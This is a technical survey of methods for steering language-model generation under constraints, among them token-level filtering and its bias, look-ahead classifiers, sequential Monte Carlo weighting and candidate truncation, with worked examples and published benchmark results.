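Ye and colleagues illustrate the problem with a shop's recommendation system that may name only products in stock. The base model gives "used soccer shoes" a probability of 0.324 and "soccer gloves" 0.06, but its most likely first word is "soccer", at 0.6. New soccer shoes are out of stock, so once the model has written "soccer", it can only recommend the gloves. The filtered model therefore recommends gloves 60% of the time and used shoes 36% of the time, although the used shoes are about five times as likely under the base model.

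In free text, the same mechanism produces odd wording. When Rohatgi and colleagues enforced the ban on "e" token by token, one story had a character who "wants to buy two hamburgars". Lipkin and colleagues describe a rule that no word may exceed five letters, under which a model can reach "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg", which obeys the rule so far but has no sensible continuation. They note that a very low total probability for the permitted next tokens is a sign of such a dead end, and sequential Monte Carlo methods use this total to shift effort to other drafts. Without such a correction, token-level filtering can also become slow. One 16-token response in the "e" experiment took 148,251 steps, presumably because the sampler kept redrawing at a point where nearly every likely token contained an "e".

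### How large the bias can be

Ye and colleagues relate the bias to F, the total probability that the base model gives to forbidden responses. They prove that for any F, there is a model and a set of permitted responses for which the KL divergence of the filtered output from the target is at least of order log(1/(1−F)).

The proof constructs a model with a two-token vocabulary and two-token responses. The model opens with token 1 with probability 1−F, and every continuation is then permitted. It opens with token 2 with probability F, and then almost always continues to a forbidden response. The filter doesn't block token 2, because one extremely rare continuation is permitted. A share F of the filtered outputs therefore begins with token 2 and ends in the rare continuation, which the target almost never produces. If F = 0.64, as in the A/B/C example, the divergence approaches 1.02 and the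 total variation distance approaches 0.64. The A/B/C filter has a divergence of only 0.17 with the same forbidden probability.

Ye and colleagues prove only that a bad case exists for every F, which doesn't support their inference that the bias occurs with every model and task. Their formula does imply an upper limit on the bias that always holds. Filtering divides a permitted response's probability by x, and the target divides it by 1−F. Since x is at most 1, no response can be more than 1/(1−F) times as likely under the target as under the filter. The KL divergence is therefore at most log(1/(1−F)), and the total variation distance is at most F. On the three safety datasets used by Einbinder and colleagues, where 76% to 86% of the base model's responses were harmless, the total variation distance between a perfect token filter and the target could be at most 0.14 to 0.24 on average.

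The bias can also be zero when F is close to 1. In another task from Rohatgi and colleagues, a model writes a string of letters, choosing a, b or c with equal probability each time, and the rule forbids c. For ten letters, F is 98%, but blocking c at each step gives exactly the right distribution because a and b leave the same chance of finishing without a c. The filter introduces bias only when the tokens it permits have different look-ahead scores. This is likely with harmful text, because an innocuous opening such as "Sure, here is how" may be much more likely to lead to harmful content than "I'd rather not".

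### Training a classifier to look ahead

The obvious remedy is to train a classifier to estimate the look-ahead score, as in FUDGE. Yang and Klein take texts whose labels are known, cut each text at every position, and give every prefix the label of the full text. A formal text of 50 tokens becomes 50 training examples, all labeled "formal", including a prefix of only one token.

Nobody can tell from the word "The" whether a text will be formal, so similar prefixes turn up with both labels. The prediction that minimises the average error is the proportion of them that end up formal, which is the look-ahead score. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a general version for any weight, which fits a model to predict the final weight from the prefix by minimising the squared error. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the prediction converges on V. In practice it contains errors, which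 can build up over a long response.

FUDGE's outputs show the effect of looking ahead. In one couplet, the second line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables the model could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable. When the topic was space, the model wrote about a "mysterious ship", although "ship" was not on the list of space words. The ship then landed on Earth, which was on the list.

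Yang and Klein also compared FUDGE with a simple method that adds a fixed bonus to every listed topic word and ignores what comes later. Crowd workers judged 75% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 49% of the simple method's. They rated FUDGE's fluency at 4.21 out of 5 and the simple method's at 2.50, because the simple method often did little more than repeat the listed words. The results favour looking ahead but don't isolate its effect, since the simple method also had no classifier. The base model was GPT2-Medium, and a newer model might fall into repetition less easily.

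The classifier should be trained on text from the base model, because V is defined by how the base model would finish a prefix. For couplets and topics, Yang and Klein generated ten million training texts with GPT2-Medium. These contained essentially no correct couplets, so a single classifier for correct couplets would have had almost no positive examples. They instead trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence ending, each of which is common enough on its own, and multiplied the three probabilities. The product equals the probability of a correct couplet only if the three properties are independent given the prefix.

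For translation from informal Spanish into more formal English, they instead trained the predictor on a separate collection of formal and informal English. This predictor estimates how the people who wrote that text would have continued a sentence, which may differ from how the translation model would continue it. Steering a translation model fine-tuned on the task still raised the average formality score somewhat, from 0.41 to 0.48, while a standard measure of translation quality barely changed (22.03 before, 22.18 after).

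### Why the exponent belongs on the final weight

Even a perfect look-ahead score is no longer exact if the sampler raises it to a power. Yang and Klein mention that multiplying the predictor's logits (its outputs before conversion to probabilities) by a constant could strengthen FUDGE, but they don't do this because it departs from Bayes' rule.

The terms in the derivation above cancel only if each step's normaliser equals the previous score. With V^a in place of V, the normaliser is the average of the next scores' a-th powers, which is not the a-th power of their average. In the A/B/C example with a = 5, the normaliser at the first token is 0.6 × 0.2^5 + 0.3 × 0.5^5 + 0.1 × 0.9^5, or 0.069, but cancellation would require it to equal the fifth power of the prompt's score, 0.36^5, or 0.006.

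A mismatch at the first token alone would do no harm because it affects all responses equally, but later mismatches depend on the path. After A, the score is 0.2 and its fifth power is 0.00032. The endings score 1 or 0, so the average of their fifth powers is still 0.2. The probability of a response through A is therefore multiplied by an uncancelled factor of 0.00032/0.2, or 0.0016. For C, the factor is 0.59/0.9, or 0.66. This makes A about 410 times rarer relative to C than it should be.

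FUDGE's topic experiment uses a milder version of the same approximation. Yang and Klein count a text as on topic if four words drawn at random from the list all appear in it. The exact look-ahead score would average the probability that all four words appear over every possible selection. Yang and Klein instead average the logarithms of these probabilities, which amounts to raising each word's predicted probability to the power of 4 divided by the length of the list.

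The same mistake can occur with rewards. Suppose one prefix always leads to a reward of 1, while a second leads to 0 or 2 with equal chance. Both have an expected reward of 1, so a sampler that puts the expected reward into the exponential treats them alike. The correct look-ahead score is the expected value of exp(r/β). With β = 1, this is 2.72 for the first prefix and 4.19 for the second, so the target weights the second prefix 1.54 times as heavily as the first.

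In both cases, the developer should apply the power or exponential to the score of the finished response, and then train the predictor on the result. Changing the steering strength later requires training a new predictor, or at least refitting the old one. Changing an exponent in the sampler takes only one line of code, which is probably why so many methods wrongly put it there.

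## Correcting token-level bias with weighted samples

Token-level reweighting is fast, but its outputs usually don't follow the target distribution. Weighting whole responses corrects this but can take millions of draws. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) combines the two approaches by generating several responses in parallel with the token-level method and keeping a running weight for each one. The weights correct for the difference between the token-level method's distribution and the target.

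### The algorithm

Lipkin and colleagues set out the procedure in a form that works with any token-level method:

1. Start N empty responses, each with a weight of 1. Papers call these drafts particles.
2. Extend every unfinished draft by one token, using the token-level method. The distribution that supplies the token is the proposal.
3. Multiply the draft's weight by a correction factor.
4. If the weights have become too uneven, resample. The program picks N drafts from the current set in proportion to their weights, with repeats allowed, and gives each one the average weight. Drafts with low weights tend to disappear and those with high weights tend to multiply.
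5. Once every draft is finished, pick one in proportion to its weight.

The correction factor is the target's probability for the new token divided by the proposal's, ignoring constants shared by all drafts. When the proposal is a filter that keeps a share k of the next-token probability, it draws each permitted token 1/k times as often as the base model would. The correction factor is therefore k, the step's normaliser, which cancels this increase. Over a whole response, the weight is the product of the shares kept. Filtering divided the response's probability by this same product, so the weight exactly cancels the inflation.

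Lipkin and colleagues show that the average weight over many draws equals the base model's chance of writing an acceptable response to the prompt. If the average is very low, the base model nearly always responds unacceptably, and a developer might prefer to refuse the prompt.

To decide when weights are too uneven, the program computes the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

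This equals N if all the weights are equal and falls to 1 if a single draft has all the weight. It is roughly the number of unweighted draws from the target that would be as informative as the N weighted ones. The program resamples when this number drops below a chosen fraction of N, such as half. Resampling at every step would also be valid, but each round discards some drafts at random, so there is no point in resampling while the weights are fairly even.

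### Restoring the target in the A/B/C example

In the A/B/C example, the token-level filter removes harmful endings only at the second token, so 60% of its responses begin with A when 33% should.

The first step keeps all the probability, so all weights stay at 1. The second step keeps 20% of the probability after A, 50% after B and 90% after C, so the weights become 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9.

| First token | Share of drafts | Weight | Product | Share after weighting |
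|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.333 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.417 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.250 |

The last column is the exact target. The average weight is 0.36, the base model's harmless rate.

With ten drafts in these proportions (six As, three Bs and one C), the weights add up to 3.6 and their squares to 1.8. The effective sample size is 3.6²/1.8, or 7.2, which is 72% of the number of drafts. With a threshold of 50%, the program would not resample.

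These shares describe a large set of drafts. A program that keeps only a few and outputs one of them still has some distributional bias, for the same reason as resampling among finished responses. With one draft, there is no other weight to compare, so the output still begins with A 60% of the time. This falls to 48% with two drafts and about 36% with ten. The total variation distance from the target is 0.267 with one draft, 0.15 with two, and about 0.03 with ten. Ten drafts remove most of the bias here, but the example has only two steps and mild weights.

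### Estimating the factor without checking every token

A filter has to check every token in the vocabulary to find out what share of the probability it keeps. Vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens, so this is too slow unless each check is very fast. Lipkin and colleagues' adaptive weighted rejection sampling (AWRS) draws from exactly the same filtered distribution while checking only a few tokens.

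The sampler draws a token from the base model and checks it. If the token fails, the sampler removes it, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws again. The first token to pass has the same distribution as under full filtering. However, the sampler doesn't sum the probabilities of all the permitted tokens, so the correction factor remains unknown.

The number of failures contains some information about the factor, since many failures suggest that little of the probability is permitted. An obvious estimate is 1 divided by the number of draws, but it is too high on average. With a true share of 0.2, and without removing failed tokens, it averages 0.40. Lipkin and colleagues instead continue drawing, from the tokens that have not yet failed, until a second token passes. This second token serves only to improve the estimate, which is

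estimated factor = (1 − r) / (n + 1)

where r is the total base probability of the tokens that failed before the first success, and n is the number of tokens that failed in both rounds together.

For example, suppose the forbidden 80% in the second step after A is a single token. The sampler draws it first with probability 0.8, and the estimate is then 0.2/2, or 0.1. With probability 0.16, the sampler draws it only in the second round, and the estimate is 1/2. With probability 0.04, the sampler never draws it, and the estimate is 1. None of these estimates is correct individually, but their average is 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.04, or 0.2, which is the correct value.

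SMC only needs estimates that are right on average, because each response then still receives the right weight on average. However, noise in these estimates makes the weights more uneven. If B and C each have a single forbidden ending too, the effective sample size in the example drops from 72% to 54%, so the program needs about a third more drafts for the same precision.

AWRS is fast because most forbidden tokens are never sampled. A forbidden token slows it down only if its probability is comparable to or higher than the combined probability of the permitted tokens. On a task where Lipkin and colleagues could also run a check of every token, AWRS typically checked two or three tokens per step. It took 0.13 seconds per example, compared with 6.91 seconds for checking every token.

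They tested the method on five tasks with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models: writing SQL database queries, writing JSON data files, translating a described goal into a formal planning language, proposing drug-like molecules, and producing strings that fit a pattern. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs (for molecules, a drug-likeness score out of 100), with seconds per example in brackets. "Filter alone" uses the fast sampler without weights. The last column gives results for drawing complete responses from the base model and discarding those that fail the check.

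| Task | Base model | Filter alone | AWRS within SMC, 5 drafts | Whole responses, 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 53.0 (0.79) | 56.9 (1.07) | 60.8 (5.33) | 60.0 (2.76) |
| JSON | 68.3 (2.37) | 78.1 (3.78) | 90.3 (10.51) | 84.5 (6.24) |
| Goals | 3.2 (1.07) | 18.0 (0.77) | 52.8 (2.62) | 20.5 (4.55) |
| Molecules | 15.0 (0.52) | 56.8 (0.58) | 56.8 (1.52) | 53.9 (1.96) |
| Patterns | 57.0 (0.10) | 99.3 (0.13) | 99.0 (0.36) | 78.1 (0.28) |

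The weights helped most on the goals task, where accuracy almost tripled, but made no difference on the molecules and patterns tasks. Lipkin and colleagues explain that the filter there permits a prefix only if some valid continuation exists, so the sampler has fewer problems later. On SQL, SMC and simple selection among ten whole responses performed about equally well, with confidence intervals that overlap almost completely, but SMC took nearly twice as long.

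Another baseline ran SMC with tokens drawn from the unfiltered base model and used the check only to eliminate drafts. With ten drafts, it scored 59.6% on SQL, 86.6% on JSON, 47.9% on goals, 79.6% on patterns and 54.9 on molecules. It was less accurate than AWRS with five drafts but faster on SQL, JSON and patterns. Building the check into the proposal evidently makes each draft more useful but requires more computation per draft.

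All these results measure whether outputs are correct, which is only indirect evidence that their distribution is closer to the target. The checks were also programs, such as parsers, that return a definite yes or no. To use AWRS with a classifier of harmful text, a developer would have to apply a threshold to the classifier's score. AWRS is attractive for that purpose because it is practical to run a neural classifier two or three times per token, but not 100,000 times. It would slow down whenever the classifier rejected most of the base model's most probable tokens.

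### Learned look-ahead scores

A filter's weights reflect a problem only after it appears in a draft. In the A/B/C example, the weights can't distinguish the three openings until the second token, and by then 60% of the drafts have started with A. A look-ahead score would flag the problem earlier, and SMC can use such a score even if it is inaccurate.

Let U be some estimate of the look-ahead score. The proposal multiplies each next-token probability by U for the extended prefix and rescales. The correction factor becomes

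factor = (sum over tokens of p(token | prefix) × U(prefix + token)) / U(prefix)

If the estimates are perfect, the numerator equals the denominator at every step, so the factor is always 1 and no correction is needed. Otherwise, the factor differs from 1 by just enough to compensate for the error. When the response is complete, the program replaces the last estimate with the classifier's actual weight for the finished text. All the estimates have cancelled by then, so their errors affect how many drafts the program needs but not the distribution it approaches as the number of drafts grows.

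Even a rough estimate of the chance of a harmless ending raises the effective sample size. If a predictor estimates the chances at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 when the true values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the effective sample size in the example is 95%, compared with 72% with the filter.

Statisticians call such estimates twists. Stephen Zhao, Rob Brekelmans and colleagues introduced learned twists for language models in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024). *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) describes the training method from that paper, contrastive twist learning. The method raises the twist's score on prefixes from the target distribution (approximated with weighted samples) and lowers it on prefixes from the distribution that the current twist produces. The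 two adjustments balance when the distributions agree.

The method learns to sample from the target distribution using samples from that distribution, so it has almost nothing to learn from when acceptable responses are very rare. Kim and colleagues show this with toxic children's stories, which a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple stories hardly ever writes. They weight each finished story by a toxicity classifier's score raised to the tenth power. Rejection sampling accepted 0.06% of stories.

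To correct this, they retrain the base model on the stories that SMC produces, train a new twist for the retrained model, and repeat. The weights are still calculated relative to the original base model, so the target stays the same. They used 100 drafts in training and 50 in testing. Over two rounds, the output's average toxicity moved towards the target's 0.91, and the method needed fewer drafts to get near it. The method also matched the target's combination of toxicity and variety more closely than two standard ways of fine-tuning the model directly.

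The evidence for the twist is weaker. The KL divergence of the learned proposal from the target fell from 7.97 to 7.03 in the first round and to 7.02 in the second. But the rejection-sampling figures imply that the original model's divergence from the same target was at most about 6.6, since the negative logarithm of the acceptance rate is 7.4 and the average log-weight under the target lowers this by at least 0.9. If the figures are comparable, the proposal was no closer to the target than the original model was, possibly because it readily wrote toxic stories but missed some kinds that the target contains, which would raise this divergence sharply.

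Retraining the base model also gives up the main convenience of steering with an external classifier. Because the program has to evaluate the twist at every step, Kim and colleagues used a very small network for it, which limits how much it can learn.

In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) use a learned proposal to deliberately sample a model's worst outputs during training, and then lower the probability of those outputs. Ordinary reinforcement learning becomes less effective at this as the model improves, because the model stops producing the bad outputs it should learn to avoid. They train the proposal with an objective that favours covering every kind of bad output, since training can't directly correct a kind that is never sampled. Each training step takes about twice the computation.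 In a toy test with two-token outputs, where they could calculate probabilities exactly, their method reduced the chance of a swear word well below the level that standard methods reached, with almost the same average reward.

### Tractable proposals for fixed rules

For some rules, a program can calculate a look-ahead score instead of learning one. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, do this for any rule that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a text token by token, moves between a fixed number of states and accepts the text if it stops in an approved state. It can check data formats and required keywords, and could also check for banned words.

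Their simpler proposal works backwards from the maximum length to mark every state from which an approved state can still be reached, then forbids tokens that lead to any other state. This prevents the output from running out of space before its brackets are closed, which can happen with an ordinary filter because it keeps allowing opening brackets as long as each one is legal.

The first proposal still treats likely and very unlikely completions alike, so the second adds a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical model of text that Dang and colleagues train to imitate the language model. A hidden Markov model and a finite automaton have the same mathematical structure, so a program can multiply them together and calculate the exact probability that the hidden Markov model would complete a prefix in a way that follows the rule. This probability serves as an approximate look-ahead score for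 the language model, and the SMC weights correct for the approximation.

Dang and colleagues tested their two proposals with Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 requests to call a software function in the right format. With an ordinary filter as the proposal, 95.4% of outputs followed the JSON format even with 16 drafts. With either of their own proposals, all outputs did. Accuracy with the largest hidden Markov model rose from 66.5% with one draft to 70.5% with four and 71.6% with 16. The ordinary filter reached 69.7% with 16 drafts.

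The SQL results show that a better proposal can do harm if the program doesn't use its weights:

| Proposal | 1 draft | 4 drafts | 8 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter | 59.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Backward calculation | 59.0 | 66.8 | 69.0 |
| With hidden Markov model | 56.2 | 67.9 | 69.1 |

With a single draft, the hidden Markov model's errors pass directly into the output, and the most sophisticated proposal was the least accurate. With four drafts, that proposal was the most accurate. With eight, the hidden Markov model added almost nothing to the backward calculation.

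The backward calculation slowed generation by a factor of 1.1, about as much as an ordinary filter. The hidden Markov model slowed it by a factor of 3.1 to 10.2, depending on its size, and took two to five hours of GPU time to prepare for each language model. The backward calculation therefore seems the better choice for most purposes. Neither version applies directly to a neural classifier of harmful text, because no automaton of manageable size reproduces such a classifier's outputs.

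### Rewards and hand-written checks

For any reward, one can estimate the look-ahead score during generation by letting the model continue a draft and scoring the result. Doing this for every candidate token would take far too much computation. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by working in blocks of 64 tokens for computer code and 512 for mathematics and science questions. The method keeps 16 drafts, multiplies each one's weight by a reward after every block, and resamples when the effective sample size is low.

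Resampling leaves duplicates. For each one with a low reward, the program generates an alternative last block, then generates two continuations of each version to estimate its future reward. It accepts the alternative with a probability that depends on how the two versions compare, in a standard procedure called a Metropolis–Hastings step.

With the model Qwen2.5-7B, the method solved 87.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, compared with 32.9% for ordinary sampling and 78.7% for SMC with the same reward but no look-ahead. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the corresponding figures were 79.0%, 49.8% and 71.0%. The gains on difficult science questions were smaller, and with one of the three models tested, sampling at a lower temperature (which favours likely tokens) did slightly better than the method, at 43.0% against 42.4%.

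The programming result needs caution because the unit tests that partly determine the reward may be the same ones the benchmark uses to score answers. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues don't say that the two sets differ. The mathematics result avoids this problem because its reward came from a separate model. The comparison also removes the look-ahead and duplicate replacement together, so it can't show which of them produced the gain.

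The procedure also isn't a faithful sampler. The weights and the acceptance rule for replacement blocks have different target distributions, so the usual guarantee of convergence doesn't cover the combination. Someone who only wants a correct program won't mind this, but may care more about the computation. On 82 of the programming problems, accuracy reached 94% at about 144,000 tokens per problem. Best-of-n levelled off at 73%, but it was a weak baseline because it ranked answers by the model's own probability instead of the reward.

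*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler design to make small models use particular constructions, such as "enjoy" followed by an "-ing" verb, in conversation with learners of English. It draws tokens from the unsteered model and steers only through the sample weights. A quick check at every step detects promising signs, such as the word "enjoy", and a stricter check parses the finished text. With hand-written checks for five constructions, the success rate of a model with 0.5 billion parameters rose from 58% to 98%. The best earlier result from prompting alone was 91%, from a model with 70 billion parameters, or 96.3% with an extra round of validation.

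An automatic judge decided whether each construction was present. It agreed with a second judge in 94.5% of cases, so the difference between 96% and 98% means little, but the rise from 58% is too large for judging errors to explain. McCurdy and colleagues always output the draft with the highest weight instead of picking in proportion to weight, which favours success over faithfulness to the target distribution. Their pairing of a low-compute check with a strict one would carry over to safety, where a small classifier could guide unfinished drafts and a larger one could score the finished responses.

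All these methods generate several drafts and return only one. A GPU can extend drafts in parallel, so ten drafts take less than ten times as long as one, but they still use memory and capacity that could serve other users. Resampling also makes it harder for chatbots to display text as they write it, because the program might later abandon the draft on the screen. The user therefore has to wait until the response, or at least a block of it, is final.

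### What the weights cannot repair

Weights cannot recover a response that the program never draws. Lipkin and colleagues note that a check on unfinished text can safely pass a prefix that won't lead to an acceptable response, because a later step will catch it. But if the check wrongly rejects a prefix that could have led to an acceptable response, the program can never draw that response. Scoring only the top-ranked tokens and forbidding the others also rules out any acceptable response that needs a forbidden token.

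A proposal that makes a response extremely rare is almost as bad as one that forbids it. For example, mistakenly raising look-ahead scores to the fifth power at each step leaves only 0.28% of drafts beginning with A. The correct weights would restore A's share to a third in an infinitely large set, but the effective sample size is only 2.4% of the draws. In a set of 100 drafts, there is a 76% chance that none begins with A. If none does, the weights of the Bs and Cs typically give an effective sample size of about 33, which looks tolerable. The formula uses only the sampled drafts, so it doesn't account for the missing third of the target.

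Resampling can also hide a loss of variety among the drafts. If one draft has nearly all the weight, resampling fills the set with copies of it and makes the weights equal. The effective sample size returns to N, even though the program now has only one opening. The copies can diverge as they are extended, but the discarded openings are lost. Metropolis–Hastings steps restore some variety but require more generation, and those used by Markovic-Voronov and colleagues rewrite only the latest block. For this reason, it is worth counting the distinct openings among the surviving drafts as well as computing the effective sample size.

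SMC also can't favor some drafts over others until their scores differ. If a response becomes harmful only in its last sentence and the look-ahead estimate doesn't predict this, all drafts keep similar weights until the end. SMC then has no advantage over drawing the same number of whole responses and weighting them.

Using more drafts doesn't correct a classifier's mistakes about finished text, because those mistakes are part of the target. Suppose that in the A/B/C example the classifier passes a tenth of the harmful endings after A and makes no other errors. A filter without weights then produces harmful responses 17% of the time. Weights reduce this to 12%, because fewer responses begin with A. More drafts can't reduce it further, since 12% of responses in the target defined by this classifier are harmful.

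## Scoring only the top-ranked tokens

Token-level reweighting needs a weight for every possible next token. An ordinary classifier reads text, so scoring a token requires adding it to the prefix and running the classifier on the result. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 200-token response would take ten million classifier runs. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, says token-level guidance is slow because of these repeated queries.

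The usual remedy is to score only a candidate set of the tokens the base model ranks highest and give every other token a probability of zero. This makes steering computationally practical, but it removes part of the target distribution. The missing part tends to grow with the steering strength, and drawing more samples can't recover it.

### CAIF and reward-augmented decoding

In CAIF, Sitdikov and colleagues cut the vocabulary twice at each step:

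1. The program takes the 100 tokens with the highest base probabilities.
2. It adds each one to the prefix, and the classifier scores the 100 resulting texts.
3. It multiplies each token's probability by its weight, which in the main toxicity experiment was the toxicity score to the power −5.
4. It keeps the 20 tokens with the highest products, rescales them and draws one.

Sitdikov and colleagues justify the first cut by arguing that low-ranked tokens don't need to be classified, because top-k sampling, a common way of generating text that draws only from the k most probable tokens, would discard them anyway. This is true only of tokens so improbable that no weight could move them into the final 20. With an exponent of −5, a very low toxicity score could easily move a token ranked in the thousands into that group.

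Deng and Raffel's reward-augmented decoding (RAD) cuts the candidates once, to the top 20 or 50 tokens. It then multiplies each token's probability by exp(strength × reward), rescales the results and samples from them. The reward is a number from 0 to 1 that GPT-2 Small predicts from the prefix and the candidate token. Deng and Raffel trained this model much as Yang and Klein trained FUDGE, but gave longer prefixes more weight. The prediction is therefore an expected reward, and putting it inside the exponential is only an approximation.

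RAD's main advance is speed. CAIF's classifier is bidirectional, so its representation of each word depends on the words after it as well as before it. Each new token therefore changes all the representations, and the classifier has to read the whole text again. RAD's reward model reads only from left to right, so the program can store its calculations for the prefix and process just the new token. The table shows how many tokens the scoring model has to process for a 100-token response, excluding the prompt.

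| Method | Tokens processed |
|---|---|
| Full vocabulary of 50,000, rereading the text each time | 252,500,000 |
| CAIF, 100 candidates, rereading | 505,000 |
| Left-to-right model, 100 candidates | 10,000 |
| RAD, 20 candidates | 2,000 |

In timed tests, CAIF was faster than GeDi and DExperts for sequences of up to 20 tokens, comparable up to 50, and slower for longer ones. Sitdikov and colleagues generated one sequence at a time, which probably favored CAIF, because an otherwise idle GPU can classify 100 short texts in parallel, while a busy server would have less spare capacity.

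Deng and Raffel estimate that generating text with GPT-2 Large takes 3.4 times as much computation when RAD scores 20 candidates, compared with 1.9 times for GeDi, 3.0 for DExperts and 4.0 for PPLM. For LLaMA 65B, they estimate that scoring 20 candidates adds 3%. By the same arithmetic, 100 candidates would add about 13%, and 1,000 would more than double the total. For GPT-2 Large, scoring a full vocabulary of 50,000 would take about 6,000 times as much computation as running the language model. RAD also needs extra memory for each candidate, so a GPU can generate fewer responses at once.

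Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) avoid most of this computation in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*. Their reward model processes the prefix once and produces a list of several hundred numbers. It then combines this list with a stored list for each token to score every token in the vocabulary. They trained the model to approximate RAD's scores, and it matched RAD on toxicity and did slightly better on sentiment.

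The drawback is that a one-pass model can represent only so many independent patterns across prefixes and tokens, fewer than 800 for a model the size of GPT-2 Small. Troshin and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows some combinations of first name and surname and blocks others. With more than 800 names, the model can't learn such a rule perfectly. The toxicity and sentiment data needed far fewer patterns. Harmful instructions may depend more on combinations, since two harmless ingredients can be dangerous together. These experiments don't test that.

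Troshin and colleagues sampled from the top 20 tokens in their main toxicity test, even though they had a score for every token. Limiting the candidates therefore saved no classifier runs, so the only remaining reason to do it was the quality of the text.

### Steering only when the model is uncertain

Another way to save computation is to skip the classifier at some steps. Sitdikov and colleagues tried steering only at every second or every fifth step. They also tried skipping steps with low entropy, where the base model gives nearly all of its probability to one or a few tokens. They reason that such tokens mostly serve grammar and have little effect on meaning.

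With an entropy threshold of 3.2, the program steers at about half of the steps, and with a threshold of 5.0 at about a fifth. On 1,000 prompts, the entropy rule did slightly better on both toxicity and perplexity than steering at fixed intervals, at about the same share of steered steps. Steering only at high-entropy steps did almost as well on toxicity as steering at every step. For sentiment, the threshold of 3.2 did equally well on neutral prompts and better on negative ones.

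These are good results for half the classifier runs, but the rule doesn't steer when the base model is confident in a harmful token. Suppose the base model gives a harmful token a probability of 0.97 and a harmless one 0.03. The entropy is only 0.13 (with natural logarithms), so the program doesn't steer, and the harmful token comes up 97% of the time. With a perfect classifier, steering would have chosen the harmless token every time. This might happen with the second half of a slur or the next step of a memorised recipe.

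A threshold of 3.2 is also high. If entropy is measured with natural logarithms, 3.2 corresponds to an even choice among about 25 tokens. The entropy of a choice among three tokens can never reach that, so the program would never steer the first token in the A/B/C example. The decision whether to refuse a request may likewise depend on a choice among a few opening words. Someone applying the rule to a chat model should probably steer the first several tokens regardless of entropy.

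### How much of the target a short list removes

Suppose the excluded tokens have a total base probability of e and an average weight of u, and the candidates have an average weight of v. (Both are averages in proportion to base probability.) Before rescaling, the excluded tokens contribute eu to the target and the candidates contribute (1−e)v. The excluded share of the target is therefore

lost mass = eu / (eu + (1−e)v)

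The lost mass is also the total variation distance between the truncated distribution and the full target at that step. Truncation removes this much probability from the excluded tokens, and rescaling adds the same amount to the candidates, so half the sum of the two changes equals the lost mass. The KL divergence of the full target from the truncated distribution is infinite, so it isn't useful here.

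If the candidate set in the A/B/C example contains only A and B, then e is 0.1, u is 0.9 and v is 0.27/0.9, or 0.3. The lost mass is 0.09/0.36, or 25%. C has only 10% of the base model's probability, but its high weight gives it a quarter of the target. If the sampler raises the scores to the fifth power, u falls to 0.59 and v to 0.011, and the lost mass rises to 86%.

What matters is the ratio of u to v, the average weight outside the set relative to the average inside.

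| Base probability excluded | Ratio 1 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 34% | 84% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 53% | 92% |

As the steering strength rises, the target concentrates on the token with the highest score. The lost mass eventually shrinks to zero if that token is in the candidate set and approaches 100% if it isn't. With 100 candidates out of 50,000 tokens, the highest-scoring token is probably outside the set unless the classifier and the base model agree. Stronger steering therefore generally needs a larger candidate set. The lost mass stays below 5% if the excluded tokens hold less than 1.7% of the base probability at a ratio of 3, but they must hold less than about 0.1% at a ratio of 55, the ratio for the fifth power in the example.

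Losses also build up over a response. If each step excludes 2% of the target's probability, only 13% of the target's 100-token responses remain possible. Much of the missing 87% probably differs from a possible response by only an unusual word or two, so most users would hardly notice. The loss is more serious if the missing responses are the only harmless ones.

CAIF's second cut is less risky because it comes after the weighting. It removes the tokens with the smallest products, so it always keeps a token with a large share of the target.

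Drawing more samples doesn't help with either cut. A sampler limited to A and B never drafts C, so correct weighting gives A 44% and B 56% however many drafts there are. The exact target is 33% for A, 42% for B and 25% for C. Exact token sampling by rejection avoids the problem because it isn't limited to a fixed list of tokens, but it requires a yes-or-no check.

A simple alternative is to give unscored tokens a default weight instead of forbidding them. If C gets the candidates' average weight of 0.3, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the distance from the target falls from 0.25 to 0.15. Since C is now possible, sequential Monte Carlo can correct the remaining error, but it needs one extra classifier run whenever a draft takes an unscored token. Troshin and colleagues do something similar in training, pushing the scores of randomly chosen tokens towards a baseline for the prefix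 so that the model has little effect on tokens it has learned nothing about. However, a default weight lets through unchecked tokens, some of them harmful or nonsensical.

### CAIF's benchmark results

Sitdikov and colleagues compared CAIF with earlier methods by steering GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts. Toxicity probability is again the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. Most of the other methods used top-p sampling with p = 0.9, which draws from the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9.

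| Method | Tokens sampled from | Perplexity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | top-p 0.9 | 25.5 | 43.1% |
| PPLM | top-p 0.9 | 32.6 | 40.0% |
| GeDi | top-p 0.9 | 60.0 | 11.2% |
| DExperts | top-p 0.9 | 32.4 | 7.5% |
| DExperts | top 20 | 20.2 | 6.4% |
| CAIF | top 20 after weighting | 15.0 | 3.3% |

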